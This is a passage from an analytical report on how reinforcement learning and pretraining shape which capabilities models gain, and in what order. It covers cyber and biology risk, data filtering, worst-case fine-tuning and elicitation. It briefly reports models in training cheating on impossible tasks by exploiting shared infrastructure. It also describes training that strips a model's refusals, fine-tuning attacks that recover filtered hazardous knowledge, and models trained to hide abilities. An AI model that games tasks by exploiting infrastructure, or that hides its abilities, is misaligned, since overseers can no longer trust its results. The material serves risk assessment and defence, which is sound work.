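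This result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because one of the starting models had already been trained by distillation. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the other starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on reasoning written by R1. The two therefore share their pretraining, and if pretraining alone determined which problems reinforcement learning would unlock, their gains should have been much more alike. Part of the mismatch may come from the tests, which allowed the distilled model nearly 32,000 tokens per answer and the other about 3,000. Still, the result supports a claim about the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins, and earlier post-training can change that model.

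### What the starting success rate reveals

The starting model's success rate is a poor guide to which problems will improve. Among rarely solved problems, its correlation with the average gain was 0.19 for the distilled model and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math. It therefore explains only about 4% and 10% of the predictable variation in gains (the squared correlation divided by R).

Duan tried several other measurements that a developer could take before training, including the probability the starting model assigned to a correct solution written by a larger model. The larger model's success rate was among the best, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. Combining all the measurements did no better than the best one alone, which explained 30% of the predictable variation for the distilled model and 24% for Qwen2.5-Math.

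Duan set each run aside in turn and tried to predict its gains. The gains of a single model from an unrelated run predicted them better than all the advance measurements combined, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 compared with 0.33 and 0.17. The single model also beat the best single measurement, though by less when Duan used separate estimates of the starting success rate.

The starting model may therefore determine much of what reinforcement learning will unlock, even though counting that model's successes does not reveal the order. Yang's two AIME problems were an extreme case, with equal success rates before training and very different ones after it. A trial run of post-training might be a better guide to the next run than more sampling from the starting model. But it cannot help with the first run on a new base model, when a developer most needs the warning.

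The order in which tasks become usable depends on their success rates after training, not on how much they gain. A task that rises from 8% to 50% stays ahead of one that rises from 1% to 45%, even though it gains less. The starting success rate predicts the final rate much better than it predicts the gain, as these rank correlations for the distilled model show.

| Success rate before training | Correlation with gain | Correlation with success rate after training |
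|---|---|---|
| Above 0%, up to about 10% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| About 10% to 50% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Above 50%, below 100% | −0.79 | 0.90 |

The negative figure arises because a problem the model nearly always solves has little room to improve. If the rankings behave roughly like normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.57 means about 70% of pairs keep their order, and 0.90 means about 86% do. Post-training therefore preserves part of the order, but least reliably among the tasks the starting model rarely solves, where most newly unlocked abilities would be.

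Some of that disorder comes from measurement. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces between one and four successes in 256 attempts about 80% of the time, so two equally hard problems can appear quite different in difficulty. Broad capabilities may also keep their order better than single problems do, since averaging scores over a hundred cyber tasks would smooth out the peculiarities of each one. But the study leaves out problems the starting model never solved, so it can't show the order in which those become solvable.

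### Unlikely moves in chess

Chess lets researchers measure how training changes a model's ranking of its options, because they can calculate the probability it gives every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares these probabilities in a 50-million-parameter model after reinforcement learning with those in the fine-tuned model it started from. The probabilities are averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning for each puzzle.

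They first tested whether reinforcement learning had only sharpened the probabilities of moves by raising them all to the same power α, as power sampling does with whole texts. Such sharpening can't change the ranking of moves.

After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the best-fitting power α was 1.35, so the model had become sharper on average. But this uniform change accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. When the researchers fitted a separate power to each position, the middle half of the values ranged from 1.14 to 2.81.

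The researchers also tracked the correct move in each puzzle. On easy puzzles, it was usually among the model's top three from the start and became more likely. On harder puzzles, a correct move more often rose into the top three from a probability below 5%, but the model also more often raised the probability of its top wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the correct move almost none. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then made the correct one the most likely.

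So reinforcement learning had both of the disputed effects, and the balance between them depended on difficulty. But a move with a probability below 5% can still turn up often in repeated sampling. A model that chooses a move 4% of the time has an 87% chance of choosing it at least once in 50 attempts, so making that move more likely is compatible with the reweighting view. Sampling would fail to reach a solution only if it required a long series of such moves, as with the decisive tokens in mathematics.

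Training can also reverse the order of two hard puzzles that began with similar chances of being solved, because it makes some unlikely moves more likely and others even less likely. Solution length probably had a more regular effect. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to consider the correct line at every depth the researchers checked, but the improvement shrank sharply as the line grew longer. Even after 1,000 training steps, few of the model's attempts included a correct line four moves deep, counting both players' moves.

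### Three tasks during one pretraining run

Mao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of order. They applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The tasks were solving arithmetic word problems, writing short Python programs, and lookup, in which the model had to find a city by linking one or two invented facts in the prompt. The table shows accuracy before training and in the best run after 500 steps with correct rewards.

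| Checkpoint | Lookup | Arithmetic | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 billion tokens | 3.0% → 97.5% | 3.5% → 8.5% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| 839 billion tokens | 22.5% → 99.5% | 3.5% → 55.0% | 0% → 0% |
| 2,098 billion tokens | 20.0% → 99.5% | 1.0% → 79.5% | 1.0% → 11.0% |
| End of main pretraining (3,896 billion) | 9.5% → 100% | 2.5% → 90.5% | 0% → 0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 55.0% → 99.5% | 13.5% → 100% | 7.0% → 23.0% |
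| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 46.5% → 100% | 20.5% → 100% | 0% → 27.0% |

With reinforcement learning, lookup became usable first, then arithmetic, then, to a lesser extent, Python. The scores without reinforcement learning did not show this order at 462 billion tokens, when arithmetic was slightly ahead of lookup. But during mid-training, the model without reinforcement learning was also best at lookup and worst at Python. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have kept the order that eventually appeared without it, but made lookup reliable more than 3 trillion tokens sooner.

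The table can't show whether the gaps shrank, because the untrained model never reached 50% on arithmetic or Python. The order also depends on the tests used. The model might have solved easier Python programs before these arithmetic problems. Random guessing among the four cities would score 25% on lookup, so the untrained scores of 20.0% and 22.5% could reflect guessing.

Some low scores before training also reflected how the model wrote its output rather than a lack of ability. For example, a model might answer the question and then write a new one, and the scoring program could take a number from the extra text as the answer. For one checkpoint of OLMo-3, a newer model, ignoring such text raised the arithmetic score before training from 15.5% to 53%. Mao and colleagues scored only one answer per question, so sampling many answers might have revealed the order earlier.

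Random variation between runs makes the arithmetic threshold hard to locate. At 1,259 billion tokens, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with scores between 1.5% and 72.5%. At the next checkpoint, after 210 billion more tokens, no run scored above 19.5%. With only one run per checkpoint, two capabilities whose thresholds are only a few hundred billion tokens apart could therefore appear in either order.

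### Training with random rewards

Mao and colleagues also replaced the correct rewards with coin flips. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any lasting improvement has to come from what the model already has and what the prompt contains. For arithmetic, they describe three stages:

- Early in pretraining, the model was "dormant". At 34 billion tokens, correct and random rewards each raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point.
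- Later it became "receptive". At the end of main pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3.
- In mid-training it became "autodidactic", or self-taught. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

The last stage was unstable. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training, 15 ended at 50% or above, while none of the 200 from main pretraining did.

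Part of the improvement may be superficial. All 15 of those runs fell below 50% when the scoring program also required the requested answer format, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to write out answers more reliably. In one test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Most runs gained little or got worse, but one rose from about 20% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy hardly changed. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the successful run must have brought out an ability the model already had.

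Mathematics and code went through the stages at different times. Arithmetic responded to correct rewards starting at about 839 billion tokens, but gained much from random rewards only in mid-training, about 3 trillion tokens later. Python barely responded to either kind of reward during main pretraining, then began responding to both at the first mid-training checkpoint, where the best random-reward run reached 19.0%. Python may have had a short receptive stage that the experiment missed, since each earlier checkpoint had only one correct-reward run and one of those runs reached 11.0%.

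OLMo-2's first large gains from random rewards on arithmetic and Python appeared together, just after its developers switched to a more selective mixture of data. That single change may have moved both thresholds. On arithmetic, OLMo-3 also responded to correct rewards before random ones, but large gains from random rewards came later in its mid-training than in OLMo-2's.

The later checkpoint might have gained more only because it wrote better answers, so that more of the randomly rewarded answers were good. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 checkpoints from just before and just after the start of mid-training on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier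 one gained 0.6.

The runs varied so much that only one of the six planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more on the earlier checkpoint's responses, whether up or down. This gives some support to the view, which Qu also mentions, that models with similar accuracy can be very different starting points for post-training. If so, even a complete record of what a base model writes would not be enough to predict the order in which post-training makes its capabilities usable.

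## Which dangerous capabilities can be trained for directly

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can grade an attempt almost instantly and the model needs few obscure facts. Dangerous capabilities often don't meet these conditions. Whether a developer can train for one directly depends on what a program can check, what the model learned in pretraining and which tools it can use. Cyber and biology differ in all three respects.

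### What a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. CSIS argues that training therefore favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. It gives this as one reason cyber capabilities have advanced faster than others. Another is that cyber operations take place entirely on computers.

Exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into control over a program, is unusually easy to score. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 flaws that developers have since fixed. It divides writing an exploit into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one without a human or model judge. The program repeats the harder checks under randomized conditions so a memorized solution fails. ExploitBench is a test, but a developer could build a training environment on the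 same plan. The 16 checks would provide partial credit, which Sun and colleagues' model needed before it could learn its puzzles.

Automatic checks can also reward an unintended method. In ExploitGym, another benchmark, a model has to retrieve a secret string that it can read only after breaking in. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 of 898 tasks, but used the intended flaw in only 157. The benchmark doesn't count the other 69 as successes, though someone training a model to attack software would.

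In laboratory biology, the equivalent of a software test is an experiment, which might take two weeks. In that time, a single computer can score about 20,000 attempts if each test takes one minute. An experiment also needs materials and skilled staff, and poor technique can make it fail even when the instructions were right.

A developer could score written answers instead, but these may not reliably predict laboratory results. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical work, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether they completed it. Training a model on written protocols might therefore improve its protocols much more than its users' laboratory results.

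Answers are easier to check in some parts of biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the model scored 10.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on organic chemistry tasks and 7.7 points higher on protein tasks, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Past experiments have answered many questions of this kind, so a developer could train on them without a laboratory. The argument from automatic checking therefore applies to individual tasks rather than to biology as a whole, which may advance unevenly.

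### Cyber skill as a by-product

A model can also acquire a dangerous capability that nobody meant to train. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, which covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. The UK AI Security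 Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found Mythos Preview more capable than earlier models.

A capability that emerges as a by-product of better coding and autonomy could come from either pretraining or post-training, since both stages improve those skills. Reinforcement learning can also reward exploitation by accident. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, weeks before a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks. They cheated by exploiting shared infrastructure, although nobody had told them to carry out cyber operations. If any of those attempts passed the automatic check, training would have reinforced the behaviour.

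Opus 4.6's two successes show that a rare ability in one model can become routine in a later one, so testing a model with many attempts can give useful warning. But Opus 4.6 is not the base model of Mythos Preview, so the comparison can't show whether post-training strengthened an existing ability or created a new one.

If exploiting software vulnerabilities relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, training on code will make models reach the elicited threshold for exploitation earlier. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train on code, and doing so should help much less with laboratory biology. Post-training could then widen the gap between cyber and biology if cyber would have come first anyway, or reverse the order if biology would have. The gap between ordinary coding and exploitation should stay small, so coding scores could be an early sign of cyber capability but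 might not give much warning.

The UK institute made a similar point after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that further gains in cyber skill could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product of general progress. The Decoder gives the by-product explanation without the "if" and reports that GPT-5.5 performed on par with Mythos Preview. Similar results from two companies are consistent with that explanation, but they would also be consistent with both companies having trained their models on cyber tasks.

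Claude Opus 5's test results suggest that general progress doesn't improve every cyber skill equally. Anthropic said it avoided training the model on cyber tasks, in a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model still outperformed Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. It came close to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, at finding flaws, but was substantially worse at exploiting them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same on automated chemical and biological tests, although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger overall in these areas based on other evidence.

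The shortfall in exploitation could come from the missing cyber training, but the models may also differ in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the shortfall only partly to avoiding that training and suggests that some abilities need a bigger model. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a model can become good at exploitation without explicit cyber training, so something else probably contributed to the shortfall.

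Anthropic has also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar to it in cyber. A successful attempt would produce this result, but only a comparison with a version trained without the restraint could show that the restraint caused it. If such efforts work, a developer can delay one capability while the others advance.

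### The same effort in two domains

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared biology and cyber more directly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in both domains. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to pretrain a similar model. They used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

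Researchers first rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer questions from existing datasets and new ones, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser.

| | Biology | Cyber |
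|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average on four outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the strongest; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on the outside tests | Not compared |

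The other open models in the biology comparison were Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were run only on the internal tests. None of the three received the same extra training as gpt-oss, so part of gpt-oss's lead may come from that training. The biology tests used a version of OpenAI's o3 with its refusals removed, while the cyber tests used the ordinary version, which almost never refused there.

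Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%, so much of the knowledge it needed must have been in the model already.

The cyber model had no refusals for training to remove. It chose not to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already received extensive reinforcement learning on general agent skills, so training on 264 more challenges added little. Fine-tuning on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3 did not help either, although distillation had greatly improved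 models in mathematics.

The model could sometimes solve challenges that it usually failed. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated its pass@k curve and estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges given 367 attempts at each. Extra reinforcement learning should be able to make some of those rare successes reliable, but here it mostly didn't. So besides solutions that are easy to check, a developer needs plenty of suitable problems and a model that hasn't already made most of the possible gains in earlier training.

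The order in which OpenAI's models reached its thresholds also fits poorly with the argument from automatic checking. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, while Wallace and colleagues placed every model they had evaluated well below "High" in cyber. This may be because OpenAI's biology tests depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining, while a complete cyberattack requires a long series of actions that reinforcement learning had not yet made reliable. The thresholds may also differ in difficulty. Automatic checking may affect how fast a capability improves once developers train for it more than it affects which capability comes first.

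OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these results and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either domain. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer open model. Worst-case fine-tuning tests have gained support, though, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat them as necessary before an open release.

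### Knowledge that pretraining left out

OpenAI had also removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction in its biology data. After training against refusals, the two performed about as well in biology as their general ability would suggest. This is not very surprising, because by Michaud and colleagues' rule, halving the share of relevant text doubles the total text a model needs to learn something, and a model trained far beyond that point would learn it anyway.

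O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed much more data in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with the full data and some without documents that might teach dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects, but scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test.

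The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them twice through a set of 24,453 relevant documents. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing post-training protections. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those protections but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

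The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training text, and each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Missing knowledge is the clearest case of a limit set by pretraining because practice can't easily replace it. A model can't deduce an arbitrary fact the way it can work out a proof from things it already knows. Suppose a procedure depends on five unknown settings, each with 100 plausible values. A model that guesses will get all five right about once in 10 billion attempts, so reinforcement learning will almost never have a success to reinforce. If a program could check each setting separately, the model would need at most 100 guesses for each.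 In laboratory biology, each of those checks might be an experiment, so missing knowledge is even harder to make up for through training.

A search tool supplies facts that a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the models much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and also given the abstract.

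When a fact is in the prompt, the model only has to read and apply it. That ability can come early. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made OLMo-2 reliable at linking facts in a prompt long before it was reliable at arithmetic or Python. A model that can search therefore doesn't need to have learned a published fact in pretraining. It only needs to be able to find and use the fact, which may be possible much earlier in pretraining. If one capability comes later than another only because it needs rarer knowledge, search could shrink the gap.

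Search only partly removes the limit. The test gave the model the right passage, while a model searching for itself has to know what to look for and which sources to trust. Search also can't find practical know-how that nobody has written down. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may offer little extra help. Their evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models.

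Later work suggests that filtering training data works better for some capabilities than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that removing whole scientific fields can give lasting protection. Filtering seems to work less well for removing niche topics or changing behaviours, such as a model's tendency to write toxic text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning may recover harmful capabilities despite filtering, though it studied models built for biological data rather than ordinary language models.

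Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. If hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming ability, a developer would have to remove a lot of ordinary code to prevent it. Filtering could therefore delay dangerous biological capabilities while leaving hacking almost unchanged. If only one of two developers with equally capable models used filtering, that developer could see the two capabilities arrive much further apart, or in a different order, than the other would.

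### Using elicitation to bound risk

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release before this question is settled, so they try to measure the worst the model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the model to perform that task as well as possible, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the real risk. The limit holds only if the testers bring out at least as much ability as anyone else will. For misuse, this means comparing the testers' skill and resources with those of likely attackers.

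The result can go out of date. Redwood Research points out that better post-training could make an already released open model more dangerous, and that no team of testers can substitute for the whole research community. A developer can forecast such improvements or repeat the tests as methods advance, though repeating them is most useful while the developer still controls the model, since it can't recall downloaded copies. Wallace and colleagues accept that their tests may have fallen short, for instance because an attacker could use better agent software or pretrain the model further on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed.

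Test results can change quickly even without a public release. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint that did better. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Small tests can make such a change look more sudden than it is, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

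Researchers can test an elicitation method by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether the method recovers it. Redwood Research notes that this test works only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed. The test can therefore show that a method recovers hidden abilities, but not that the method would find a strategy that further reinforcement learning could produce.

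Developers therefore need a safety margin for capabilities that later training might add. Redwood Research mentions such a margin but doesn't suggest a size, and the three positions on post-training imply different sizes.

If post-training only reweights what a model can already do, the margin can be expressed as a success rate. Suppose experience suggests that further training raises the log-odds of success by at most 6. Any task that the model solves in at least 0.25% of attempts could then reach a 50% success rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.25%, testers need about 1,200 attempts without a success. If the log-odds could rise by 12, they would need nearly 490,000 attempts to rule out the correspondingly lower rate. A program could score 1,200 attempts at a software exploit in about a day, but experts would take far longer to judge 1,200 laboratory protocols. Testers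 may therefore need a wider margin for biology, where they can't measure such low success rates.

If reinforcement learning builds new strategies, a model that fails the complete task half a million times might still learn to do it. Testers should therefore also measure the separate skills and try training the model on the task, giving partial credit and starting with easier problems. If the model has every essential skill and a program can score the result, a cautious developer should assume that someone will eventually train it to combine them. If the model lacks essential knowledge that nobody has published, a smaller safety margin may be enough. For the same test score, this usually means allowing for more improvement in cyber than in biology.

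If the effect depends on the state of the model, no single margin will work. The developer would need to do trial training runs for each capability, with several random seeds, and repeat them after any major change to the training data. Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints had the same score before training and very different scores after it, so a fixed margin could be very misleading. The margin should be widest where the model has just begun to succeed occasionally, because a little more training can add the most there. Before an open release, the trial runs should also include solutions from a stronger model, since an attacker could use those to supply the first successes.
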